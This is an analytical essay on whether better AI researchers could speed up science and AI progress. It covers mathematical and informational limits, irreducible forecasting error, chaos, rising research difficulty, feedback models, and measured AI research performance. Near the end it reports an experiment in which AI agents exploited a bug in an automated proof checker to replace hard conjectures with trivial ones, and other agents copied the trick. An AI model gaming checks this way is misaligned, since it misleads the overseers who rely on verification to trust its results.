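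Better drugs also need smaller trials. The number of patients needed to detect an effect falls with the square of its size, so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many. Amodei argues that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by only a few months, so researchers need many patients to measure its benefit. The first COVID-19 vaccines, which worked very well, won approval in about nine months. They also had unusual funding and political support, so a good drug for an ordinary disease would probably take longer.

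Simulation can replace some physical tests altogether. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, a task that could take laboratory scientists months or years. But DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 structures that scientists had measured over half a century. Where no such collection exists, a simulation needs either new data or a theory accurate enough to replace it. Jones adds that predicting protein shapes is only one step in making a drug, so AlphaFold has not sped up the whole process nearly as much.

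New instruments can raise the limit on how fast science progresses. Amodei notes that the cost of reading a genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude in about two decades. In Jones's model, once AI does its tasks at no cost, a laboratory spends its whole budget on the remaining ones. If a researcher then halves the cost of all those tasks, progress is twice as fast, whatever the value of θ, and a tenfold cut makes it ten times as fast.

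But inventing and building an instrument takes time. Engineers spent about ten years building the Large Hadron Collider, and better designers could have shortened that work, but not to a week. The two researchers in the opening case had only one year. In particle physics, the better one might spend the whole year designing a machine and finish with no measurements.

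## Are there problems with no better solution to find?

A problem can have a limit on how good an answer any researcher can find, even with unlimited computers, instruments and time. There may be a proof that no better method exists, the available data may not contain the answer, or the system may be chaotic, so that tiny errors soon ruin any prediction.

### Limits that mathematicians can prove

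Sorting a list by comparing two items at a time takes a provable minimum number of comparisons. A list of n items can start in n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 different orders. Each comparison has two outcomes, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᵏ orders, and sorting takes at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case. Five items have 120 possible orders, which is more than 2⁶ = 64, so no method can always sort them in six comparisons, though seven are enough.

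Any method that sorts a million items by comparing pairs needs at least about 18.49 million comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, which von Neumann devised in 1945, needs at most 18.95 million. A researcher far above the human maximum could therefore reduce the worst case by at most about 2.4%.

In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon proved a similar limit for communication. If a channel carries a range of frequencies B, and the signal is S/N times as powerful as the noise, the highest rate at which it can carry data reliably is

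C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

A telephone line with a range of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as powerful as the noise can carry at most about 30,000 binary digits a second. Shannon proved in 1948 that codes approaching this limit exist, but he didn't show how to build a practical one. Engineers first came close in 1993, so able researchers had 45 years of useful work to do after the limit was known.

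### Irreducible error in forecasting

Irreducible error is what remains after someone has made the best possible use of the available data. Forecasters often measure error with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the best probability anyone could give is p, and a forecaster says f, then

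expected score = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

Only the last term depends on the forecaster. If a candidate has a 70% chance of winning an election, the best possible forecaster has an expected score of 0.21, and one who says 60% has an expected score of 0.22. Lower scores are better, but greater ability can't bring the expected score below 0.21 without new information.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that many important tasks have high irreducible error and that humans are already close to the limit. They think few real-world tasks leave as much room above human skill as chess does. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

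The best-known comparisons of human and AI forecasting are consistent with the prediction, but they date from 2025. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported results from its test ForecastBench. Superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records, had a Brier score of 0.081, better than the 0.101 of the best AI model, GPT-4.5. The institute projected that AI would match them around November 2026. In the summer of 2025, a system from the British company Mantic came eighth in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament with mostly human entrants.

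The eighth-place system beat most individuals, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about trained people, especially in teams. Refuting it would take a clear lead over a good team on geopolitical questions, so even a tie with superforecasters would not be enough. But much stronger models have appeared since these comparisons. The economist Noah Smith, in *Superintelligence is already here, today* (2026), lists forecasting among the skills at which AI had become much better over the previous year, though he gives no scores.

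Nobody knows the irreducible error on ForecastBench's questions either. An election happens only once, so we can't observe how often a candidate would win if it were repeated. A better forecaster can show that a supposed limit was too pessimistic, but a long run without improvement doesn't prove that people have reached the real limit.

Small gains near a limit can also be worth a lot. Suppose a betting market keeps offering even odds on events that happen 55% of the time. A forecaster who knows the true chance has an expected Brier score of 0.2475, only 1% better than the market's 0.25. Yet if that forecaster bet a tenth of their money on each of 1,000 such events, they would typically end up with about 150 times their starting money. A researcher who chooses experiments for years might similarly gain a lot from being slightly better at each choice.

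### Persuading people to give money

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

This does not quite meet the terms of the prediction, because although giving money away has a cost, people often donate willingly and may be glad they did. Narayanan and Kapoor had made this objection to an earlier test, in which participants could give up a £20 bonus to charity. A closer test would ask people to do something they would regret, but researchers could hardly do that ethically if the stakes were high.

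The result counts against the broader idea that skilled humans are near the limit of persuasion. If AI can raise nearly three times as much money as professionals, the limit on that task is at least that far above them. Some of the advantage may come from speed, because an AI system can find relevant facts faster than a canvasser. The result still shows that experienced professionals can be far from the limit without anyone noticing.

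### Chaos

In a chaotic system, unlike one with irreducible error, better measurements do help, but only a little, as in the earlier example of a forecast whose error doubles every day. An initial error e becomes e × 2ⁿ after n steps, so a forecast that remains useful until the error reaches E lasts

n = log₂(E / e)

steps. A thousandfold gain in precision adds the same ten or so steps whether the forecast previously lasted five steps or fifty. Doubling the length of a 50-step forecast would take measurements about 10¹⁵ times as exact.

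Weather forecasts have gained about one day of useful range per decade, and meteorologists usually put the limit for day-to-day prediction at about two weeks. A far better researcher might close much of the gap between current forecasts and that limit, but could not predict whether it will rain on a given day next year.

The same sensitivity can make a chaotic system easy to steer, because small pushes have large effects. In the early 1980s, NASA engineers redirected an old satellite, ISEE-3, toward a comet using small engine burns and several passes by the Moon. It reached the comet in 1985. A researcher who can't predict a system far ahead may still be able to control it by correcting its course often.

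### Is intelligence itself near a limit?

The limits discussed so far apply to particular problems, but in March 2026 Chollet proposed one that would apply to all problems. He described intelligence as "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound" and compared improving it to making a ball rounder, not a tower taller. Once the ball is nearly spherical, further rounding makes little difference. His 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* describes such a ratio in more detail, as roughly how much skill a system gains from a given amount of experience and built-in knowledge.

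Chollet accepts that even clever individuals are not quite at the bound, and that machines will have other advantages, including greater speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall. But he thinks people can get most of these from external tools. In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell agrees that intelligence is not a single quantity like height, but considers Chollet's post mostly wrong.

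A ratio of this kind may well have an upper bound, but that doesn't show humans are near it. Physics limits how much of a fuel's heat an engine can turn into work, yet the first practical steam engines, built in the early 1700s, converted only about 1% of the energy in their coal. Chollet offers no comparable measurement for the human mind, and neither did Yudkowsky when he argued the opposite in *That Alien Message*.

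Even if humans were near the bound, small improvements could add up. Suppose a discovery depends on 50 steps of reasoning, and a researcher gets each one right 95% of the time. The researcher will get all 50 right in about 8% of attempts. One who made no mistakes would succeed about 13 times as often, despite being only about 5% better at each step. The real difference would be smaller, because researchers check their work and correct mistakes, but humans near the bound Chollet describes could still produce much less than a researcher at it.

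In *Superintelligence is already here, today*, Smith raises the narrower possibility that humans are near the theoretical maximum at finding patterns in sparse data and turning them into judgement. He suggests that AI may surpass Terence Tao at mathematics but never be much better than a thoughtful person at deciding where to have lunch. His evidence is that chatbots don't seem to have become much more intelligent in conversation, even though AI has improved greatly at mathematics and coding.

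If Smith is right, research taste might improve little above the human maximum, because it is largely judgement from sparse evidence. But casual conversation is a poor test of this, because choosing lunch leaves little room for skill and a person may not recognise judgement better than their own. Similarly, a club player who loses to both Carlsen and Stockfish learns little about which is stronger.

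### A thousand times better at choosing experiments

Kokotajlo and Lifland claim nearly the opposite. They estimate that AI could become at least 1,000 times better than the best humans at selecting experiments. They argue that returns don't seem to diminish sharply at the top of the human range, and they see no reason to think that humans are near the limits of general intelligence.

The first reason rests largely on their survey of eight people, and data on humans can't rule out a curve that levels off just above the best human. The survey put the factor between the median researcher and the best at 3.25, so a factor of 1,000 above the best human would take almost six more gaps of that size.

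Their other reason is better, but it is mainly a lack of evidence for a ceiling. AI systems don't have to be the size of a brain or learn the way it does, so there is probably some room above the human maximum, but this doesn't show how much.

At the 5% success rate from the opening example, choosing experiments perfectly would account for a factor of 20 out of the extra 1,000. The remaining factor of 50 would have to come from making each useful experiment more valuable. Some discoveries are valuable enough, such as the transformer, whose estimated 350-fold gain in efficiency equals about 590 successive improvements of 1%. But a researcher could sustain a factor of 50 only if there were always more such discoveries to find.

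Some error in choosing experiments is also unavoidable. One reader of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes taste as rules of thumb, learned from past experiments, about which new experiments will be informative. These rules become less reliable as research moves into unfamiliar areas. If no past result bears on whether a new idea will work, even a perfect reasoner has to run the experiment to find out.

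Kokotajlo and Lifland say they are uncertain, comparing themselves to a caveman who wades into the sea until it is too deep to stand, then wonders how deep it gets miles from shore. *AI 2027* shows the progress multiplier reaching 1,000,000 by 2035, but they agree that it must level off somewhere. They put little effort into estimating where, because they think the story would be much the same if the multiplier stopped at 1,000.

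### How a cap changes the forecast

The later *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* includes an upper limit on taste, so its AI systems eventually approach what the forecasters call the limits of intelligence. They report that these limits slow the approach to superintelligence somewhat, but usually not greatly.

A simplified cap, invented here, shows why. Let U be how many times better than the best human a system's taste would be without a limit, and let M be the highest multiple possible. Then

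capped taste = M × U / (M − 1 + U)

This equals 1 for the best human and approaches M as ability rises. The table uses the forecasters' factor of 3.7 for each increase in ability as large as the gap between the median researcher and the best.

| Gaps above the best human | No cap | Cap of 1,000 | Cap of 100 | Cap of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.7 | 13.5 | 12.1 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 51 | 48 | 34 | 8.5 |
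| 6 | 2,566 | 720 | 96 | 10.0 |

The forecasters' superintelligent AI researcher is two gaps above the best human. At that level, it hardly matters whether the cap is 100, 1,000 or infinite, but a cap of 10 removes more than half the advantage. Their finding that limits matter little therefore depends on the limits being far above human level, and Chollet's argument gives reason to doubt that they are.

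### How much room is left in machine learning?

Machine learning has its own irreducible error. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and no model can predict perfectly, because a sentence can continue in many reasonable ways. In the 2022 Chinchilla paper, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the average error, or loss, with the formula

loss = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

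where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of pieces of text used in training. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion pieces of text, the loss is about 1.94. Even an infinitely large network with unlimited text would still have a loss of 1.69, which is only 13% lower. In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues reanalysed the data and put the floor at 1.82, which leaves about 8%.

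Researchers could still have had a lot left to find in 2022 despite those figures. The formula describes only one family of networks, and small differences in loss can go with large differences in ability. For example, the formula gives a loss of about 2.5 for a network the size of GPT-2 trained on 20 billion pieces of text, which is less than a third higher than Chinchilla's. Researchers have also made language models much more capable since 2022 by training them on other tasks, such as mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check, and the floor on predicting text doesn't limit performance on those tasks.

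Forecasters usually ask instead how much further better algorithms could reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that training the first AI system able to fully automate AI research takes 10²⁸ operations. It estimates that training could become about 10,000 times as efficient before it was as efficient as human learning. This fits a common rough estimate that a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 10²⁴ in 30 years.

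Forethought then adds possible gains beyond human learning, such as better data and better learning algorithms, though it says this part involves a fair amount of guesswork. The total is 6 to 16 factors of ten. Kokotajlo and Lifland mention two other figures, both default settings in forecasting models. The table converts all three into years of recent progress, using the tenfold yearly growth in effective compute given in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*.

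| Source | Possible gain in efficiency | Years of recent progress |
|---|---|---|
| GATE, a model by Epoch AI | 10⁴ | 4 |
| Forethought | 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ | 6 to 16 |
| Davidson's 2023 model | 10¹² | 12 |

The lowest and highest figures differ by a factor of a trillion, though they start from different AI systems. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider GATE's limit far too low. In most simulations of METR's simple model, AI becomes between 1,000 and 10 million times as efficient by 2035, and the upper part of that range would exceed GATE's limit. However, the model projects current trends, which don't show where a limit lies.

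Even Forethought's lowest figure would allow researchers far above the human maximum. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* draws on Greenblatt's estimates and suggests that a millionfold gain could put each AI researcher ahead of the top human expert by about three times the gap between the top expert and the median. In the table of caps, such a researcher has 51 times the taste of the best human if taste is uncapped.

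Ability could also keep improving after efficiency reaches its limit. Kokotajlo and Lifland distinguish between reaching an old level of performance with less computing and reaching a new level with the same computing. They point out that Carlsen could study chess for billions of years without becoming as good as the best programs. Older training methods might likewise never match newer ones, however much computing they had. Measuring only how much computing researchers need to reproduce old results would miss this kind of progress.

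### Choosing a different problem

A researcher who reaches a ceiling can often change the problem. The limit on sorting applies only to methods that compare items. To sort a million whole numbers between 1 and 1,000, a program can go through the list once, count how often each number occurs, and write the numbers out in order. Telephone engineers could not exceed Shannon's limit, but they later sent millions of bits a second over the same copper wires by using frequencies far above those of speech.

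Scott Alexander's essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes how the airspeed record rose through three or four generations of technology, including propellers and jets. Engineers improved each one until it neared its limits, then replaced it. The last generation reached about 3,500 kilometres an hour, a record that Alexander thinks still stands because there was not enough economic or regulatory will to develop anything faster.

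The example shows why a limit on one method is weak evidence of a limit on the whole field. But finding a replacement isn't guaranteed, and some limits apply to every method. For example, no engine can produce more energy than it receives, however it is designed. Solving a different problem may also not help the person who needs the answer, just as a cure for one disease doesn't help a patient who has another.

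An AI company has more freedom to switch methods than most employers of researchers, because it wants more capable systems and doesn't much care whether the improvement comes from the network's design, the training data or the tasks the system practises on. A better researcher could leave a nearly exhausted method sooner and choose a more promising one, which is part of research taste. This helps only if another method is within reach.

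### Patterns too complex for people

Smith now argues that machines could transform science even if their judgement never became much better than ours. Some regularities, which he calls "cloud laws", may be too complicated for a person to grasp or explain but still reliable enough to use. Researchers spent decades looking for simple rules behind human language with little success, but large language models now write fluently even though nobody can state the rules they follow. Smith wonders whether turbulence, plasmas and economies have similar regularities.

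This is partly a reply to Chollet's point that people can make up for their mental limits with tools and colleagues. People who work together have to put what they know into words or equations. If a pattern depends on thousands of small influences at once, no one on the team can understand it well enough to pass it on. An AI system could use the whole pattern without simplifying it.

Smith attributes this advantage more to memory and data handling than to greater intelligence. Memory, unlike speed, is part of researcher quality, because a researcher who can consider far more evidence at once may achieve more with the same time and equipment. Returns to researcher quality could therefore be high even if Chollet is right about his conversion ratio.

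Weather forecasting offers some support for Smith. In 2023 DeepMind introduced GraphCast, a program that learned from about 40 years of weather records instead of calculating with the equations of physics. For forecasts up to ten days ahead, it beat the leading conventional system on about 90% of the measures its developers tested. Meteorologists had not extracted everything useful from their data, though GraphCast did not remove the limit set by chaos.

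Such patterns may add less in practice than Smith hopes. Engineers already control many systems they can't describe exactly, by measuring the result and correcting it. A thermostat keeps a room at the right temperature without a model of the walls, the weather or the people inside. Where frequent correction works that well, a machine that understood the whole pattern would have little left to improve.

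## Do harder problems cancel out greater ability?

A field can be far from any ceiling and still yield less each year for the same effort, because researchers tend to make the easier discoveries first. Critics of the idea of an intelligence explosion often argue that this decline would prevent one. Their argument is about whether progress speeds up as researchers improve and the remaining problems get harder, not about how much more a better researcher achieves on today's problems.

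If a field's problems become twice as hard, a researcher twice as good as her predecessor will make discoveries only as fast as the predecessor did when the problems were easier. The field's rate of discovery won't have risen, but it would have halved if the predecessor had stayed. Returns to researcher quality can therefore be high even in a field where progress never accelerates.

### Falling research productivity

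Economists measure rising difficulty by how much research it takes to keep a technology improving at a steady percentage rate. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, use the relation

growth rate = effective number of researchers × research productivity

Bloom and colleagues report that ideas are getting harder to find everywhere they looked. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years. Sustaining that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each researcher contributes less than an eighteenth as much to the growth rate.

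Lecture slides on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find* put the fall in productivity at 6.8% a year, which halves it about every ten years. According to the slides, the count of researchers is the industry's research spending divided by the wage of a highly skilled worker. Since that spending includes equipment, part of the 18-fold increase may reflect more expensive machines.

The fall in productivity also depends on measuring progress in doublings. The number of transistors on a chip grew about 3 million-fold between 1971 and 2014, so productivity measured in transistors added per researcher each year rose more than 100,000-fold.

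In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad adds examples from other fields. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. In developed countries, spending on agricultural research rose by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields dropped by 15%. The fall in drug approvals is partly due to regulation rather than difficulty, because since 1962 American law has required stronger proof that a drug works.

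These figures show how much more work human researchers need to do, but not what abler researchers would achieve. The chip industry mostly added people, who may have been slightly less able than those it already had. If it first hired the ablest 0.1% of some population and later the ablest 1.8%, the average would have fallen by about 0.9 SD. On the AI Futures taste scale, that drop would explain a factor of only 1.5 in the 18-fold increase.

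### Thorstad, Walsh and Yampolskiy

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting any fish back. The first fish caught are near the surface and easy to fool, and the ones left are deeper and warier. He grants AI systems one advantage because they can hold far more knowledge, while human researchers must spend longer and longer learning what their predecessors found. But he argues that easy discoveries run out because of the nature of the problems, regardless of who works on them, so AI researchers would face the same difficulty.

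He accepts that this may hardly matter for a short advance. But over many rounds of self-improvement, even a small decline compounds. If each round makes the next one 10% harder, the work is about 117 times as hard after 50 rounds. Ability compounds too, and researchers who became 10% better each round would exactly keep up with the difficulty. The fishing analogy shows that progress accelerates only if ability grows faster than difficulty, but not whether it will.

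Thorstad also criticises Chalmers's example of Alan Turing, in which a slight advantage in intelligence led to a computer. Turing worked when computing was new and easy discoveries were plentiful, so his success is weak evidence about returns after decades of research. Many of his contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. This second criticism is weaker against claims about researcher quality, because researcher quality already means achievement in research rather than general intelligence.

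Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, argues that AI systems have usually improved quickly at first and then stalled. If each generation's improvement is half the size of the last, he says, a system could improve forever without getting beyond twice its original intelligence. That limit assumes the first improvement is half the starting level. The total gain is always twice the first gain, so a system whose first improvement made it 11 times as intelligent would approach 21 times its original intelligence. Halving gains rule out unlimited growth, but a large first improvement could still take a system far beyond the human maximum.

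Walsh adds an argument that Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, called the "complexity brake". As scientists learn more about a natural system such as the brain, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to make further progress. The difficulty of the next problem could therefore grow faster than researchers' ability, even if that ability grew exponentially.

Yampolskiy agrees that a system would probably use up easy improvements early, but he replies that shrinking gains can add up without limit and that a system's discoveries may become more valuable as it improves. He considers it just as possible that returns will not diminish, which is a reason not to treat Walsh's series as a prediction. However, he offers no measurements to show which pattern is more likely.

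### When difficulty makes ability worth more

Harder problems can increase a better researcher's advantage. Suppose the quality of a researcher's ideas follows a bell curve, and solving a problem takes an idea at least 3 SD above the researcher's average. About one idea in 740 is that good, so the researcher needs about 740 attempts. A researcher whose average is 1 SD higher needs an idea only 2 SD above their own average, which takes about 44 attempts.

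| Idea needed, in SD above the first researcher's average | Attempts by the first researcher | Attempts by the better researcher | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 | 2 | 3-fold |
| 2 | 44 | 6.3 | 7-fold |
| 3 | 740 | 44 | 17-fold |
| 4 | 32,000 | 740 | 43-fold |
| 5 | 3.5 million | 32,000 | 110-fold |

A better researcher's advantage grows with the difficulty of the problem because a bell curve thins out faster and faster towards its end. A small improvement in the average idea saves a few attempts on easy problems, but makes success on the hardest ones over a hundred times as likely.

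Progress can still slow down. When the standard rises from 3 to 5 SD, the better researcher's advantage grows from 17-fold to 110-fold, but this researcher needs about 700 times as many attempts as before. To keep the old pace, the researcher's average idea would have to improve by another 2 SD. By the same arithmetic, the 18-fold fall in chip research productivity would correspond to a rise in the standard from 3 to about 3.8 SD, and researchers whose average idea was 0.8 SD better would have cancelled it.

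The example assumes that attempts are independent and take equal resources, that both researchers' ideas vary equally, and that both recognise a success. Its SDs measure variation among one researcher's ideas, not among researchers, so someone 1 SD more able than their colleagues might have ideas that are only 0.2 SD better on average. The number of attempts needed would then fall by a factor of 1.9 at a standard of 3 SD and 2.8 at 5 SD. A researcher could also need fewer attempts because their ideas vary more, even if the average is no better. With a spread 25% wider, the attempts needed at 3 SD fall from 740 to about 120.

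The shape of the distribution matters even more. If the quality of ideas followed an exponential distribution, which thins out at a steady rate, raising the average by 1 SD would reduce the attempts needed 2.7-fold on any problem that requires an idea better than the new minimum. Under a power law with an exponent of 3, the reduction would be 2.0-fold for problems 3 SD above the average and only 1.6-fold at 5 SD, so greater ability would help less on harder problems. Very good ideas are less rare under a power law, so an ordinary researcher who keeps trying is more likely to find one. No one has measured the distribution for AI research, and its far end, which matters most, is the hardest part to measure.

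### Does each new level of ability find its own easy discoveries?

In the attempts example, the same problem is harder for one researcher than for another. The fishing analogy can allow for this too, since a boat with a longer line can reach depths where nobody has fished, and some of the fish there may be easy to catch. The reader who objected to Davidson's constant factor similarly expected that each AI system that became the world's most intelligent researcher would reach new problems, some of them easy for it to solve.

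This can sustain progress only if each increase in ability brings enough new easy discoveries within reach. If each increase brings another 100 discoveries of equal value, every generation can achieve as much as the last. If the first increase brings 100 and each later one brings half as many as the one before, the total never exceeds 200, so a limit similar to Walsh's still applies.

A new kind of researcher probably finds an especially large supply of discoveries suited to its strengths, but only once. AlphaFold found such a supply because its strengths were so different from those of laboratory scientists. A slightly better version would share most of those strengths, so AlphaFold would already have made many of the discoveries that suited it.

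AI systems trained mainly on human writing may also be unable to form concepts that humans lack. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues discuss this hypothesis in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report from June 2026. They think it highly improbable that a language model trained only on science from before Newton would reason its way to general relativity. If the hypothesis is right, more capable systems would sooner run out of discoveries that can be made with human concepts, without gaining access to many others. However, the thought experiment is not a fair test of an AI researcher, because a researcher can also run experiments and learn from them.

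AI companies could check the argument against their own records. If it is right, each more capable system should produce a burst of discoveries when it starts work, including some that the previous system missed despite many more attempts. It would be evidence against the argument if these bursts got steadily smaller, or if the previous system made the same discoveries when it had more time.

### The condition for acceleration

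The AI Futures model reduces the race between ability and difficulty to a comparison of two exponents. Let S be software efficiency, which doubles when a given level of AI capability needs half as much training compute. Let T be research taste and X be experiment throughput. Then

growth rate of S = T × X / S^β

The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly research gets harder. Each doubling of S makes the next doubling 2^β times as hard. Now suppose that better software also makes AI researchers better, so that T grows in proportion to S^m, and that X stays fixed. In suitable units,

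growth rate of S = X × S^(m − β)

If m is greater than β, the growth rate rises as S rises, so better taste alone accelerates progress. If m equals β, growth is exponential. If m is smaller, each doubling takes longer than the last, even though the researchers keep improving. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| m − β | Second doubling | Third | Fourth | Total for ten doublings |
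|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3.3 years |
| 0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| −0.5 | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months | 75 years |

In the first row, the formula implies infinitely many doublings within about 3.4 years. Real progress would stop following the formula well before then, because m falls towards zero as taste approaches a ceiling.

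The value of m depends on how fast better software raises ability and how much each SD of ability adds to output. On the AI Futures taste scale, a tenfold gain in taste takes about 5.5 SD. Greenblatt's main estimate is that a tenfold gain in software efficiency makes an AI researcher 1.2 SD better, which gives an m of about 0.22. His steepest estimate is 6 SD, which gives an m of 1.1. If β is 1, progress accelerates only with the steepest estimate. Both values of m come from extending the human curve above the human maximum, so m would be lower if returns weakened there.

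Lifland's parameters from December 2025 gave a 38% chance that m exceeds β. Progress isn't necessarily slow if m doesn't exceed β, because the full model also includes growing computing power and faster, cheaper AI labour. In the median simulation, AI still went from automating a company's coding to superintelligence in five years. After considering what the model leaves out, Lifland gave his own median as two years.

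### How strong is the feedback now?

Cunningham and colleagues use a broader condition that covers everything AI contributes to research, not just taste. They multiply three quantities, and progress accelerates without any growth in outside inputs if the product exceeds 1:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research both seem to have tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score. Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points. For the feedback to sustain itself, those 7 points would have to triple research effort. They put this at about 15% more effort per point, though with compounding it is closer to 17%.

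For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. AI tools had no clear benefit for engineers at that time, but Anthropic's engineers more recently reported a fourfold gain in productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think even 9% is very likely an overestimate, because it relies on the engineers' own impressions and because much of research isn't labour.

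The conclusion is sensitive to the return to research. Another cited estimate is that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. If research inputs still only tripled, the return would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 8% per point, just below the engineers' 9%. A twofold gain in productivity, the top of the range METR found in a survey of technical workers, would give only 4% per point, which is below both thresholds.

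The same calculation can treat higher quality as extra copies. Cunningham and colleagues infer from a 2023 study that one more ECI point is equivalent to roughly 15% to 30% more copies of an AI worker. How much this adds to research effort depends on the share of research spending that goes to running those workers. If the figure is 30%, that share would need to be about half before the feedback could sustain itself. If it is 15%, the feedback would fall just short of sustaining itself even if all research spending went to AI workers. No company has published this share, but OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

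The effect of capability on research is probably rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

An acceleration could also be brief. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to improve some algorithms much more than others, especially those that can be tested quickly and with few resources. If a program already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, even a perfect researcher can only double its speed. Further progress would depend on parts of the work where AI helps less, perhaps including research taste.

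### Would 18 times as many AI researchers be enough?

Genewein and colleagues argue that rising difficulty may be "perhaps only a minor friction" once AI systems can do research. An AI company could run about 20 times as many artificial researchers within hours by taking computers from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. They assume that effective compute grows tenfold each year, so after a little over a year a company could run 18 times as many for the same cost. The chip industry took four decades to achieve an equivalent increase in researchers.

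But difficulty rises with progress, not with time. In chips, an 18-fold increase in effort covered about 21 doublings, so each doubling made the next only 14% harder (β of about 0.19). In AI algorithms, inputs and efficiency have both tripled each year, which implies a β of about 1 if progress is proportional to effort. An 18-fold increase in effort would then sustain that pace for only about four doublings, or less than three years.

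Tenfold yearly growth in the number of artificial researchers would still exceed the threefold yearly growth in the effort needed. However, only a factor of three in Genewein and colleagues' estimate comes from better algorithms, and the rest comes from better hardware and more spending. With a fixed stock of computers, adding researchers would therefore only just keep up with the rising difficulty, even if extra copies were as useful as the first ones and never had to wait for experiments. Progress would then accelerate only if the researchers also became better.

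Genewein and colleagues expect more capable systems to propose better hypotheses and need fewer experiments. They also warn that it may become harder to tell whether a superhuman system has succeeded. In one experiment they describe, AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures. When the agents began to struggle, one found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a conjecture with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents reported the cheating but could not stop it.

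## Where AI already beats human researchers, how much more does it achieve?

AI systems now beat skilled people at some research tasks. On those tasks we can measure what a superhuman researcher produces instead of extrapolating from human researchers. But the measurements are hard to interpret, because the AI system usually had more attempts, more working hours or more feedback than the people did. Those advantages come from speed, numbers and spending, so only the part of the lead that would remain without them is due to researcher quality.

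### Making code run faster

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a test that the company repeats with each new model. The model receives code that trains a small neural network and has to make that code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

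Mythos Preview's speed-up was therefore 13 times the human's, but only 2.9 times as large when counted in doublings (5.7 against 2). Neither figure measures how much faster real AI research would go. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved.

The human's short working time matters too. Suppose the researcher needs two hours for the first doubling and four for the second, which gives a 4-fold speed-up in six hours. If every later doubling also took four hours, the researcher would reach 52-fold after about 21 hours, and much of the model's lead would be due to speed. If each doubling took twice as long as the one before, 52-fold would take about 107 hours. If the researcher never got past 10-fold, the lead beyond that point would be due to quality. A month-long trial with the same person would help distinguish these cases.

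The comparison between models is more reliable, since they all did the same task. The speed-up rose from 3-fold to 52-fold in eleven months. If effective compute grew about tenfold in that time, and Greenblatt is right that this adds 1.2 SD of ability, each SD multiplied the speed-up by about 11. The AI Futures figure for research taste is 1.53. However, the conversion is unreliable because AI companies train their models heavily on code that a computer can check, so the models probably gained much more than 1.2 SD at this particular task.

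### Nine agents and a weak teacher

A harder test comes from Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 experiment at Anthropic. They gave AI agents an open problem in AI safety, which is how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. The problem stands in for a future in which humans have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The score was

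performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where "student" is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the weak teacher, and "ceiling" is its accuracy after learning from correct answers. A score of 0 means that the student is no better than its teacher.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, about seven times the 112 hours that the two people would have worked between them at eight hours a day. The agents were also free to invent new methods, while the people were improving existing ones. The 0.23 is therefore a fair measure of what earlier methods achieve when competent researchers tune them, but it probably underestimates what two inventive researchers could do.

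Scores on this task can't go much above 1, so the agents' advantage of 4.2 times is nearly the largest possible. A system far better than Opus 4.6 would score almost the same.

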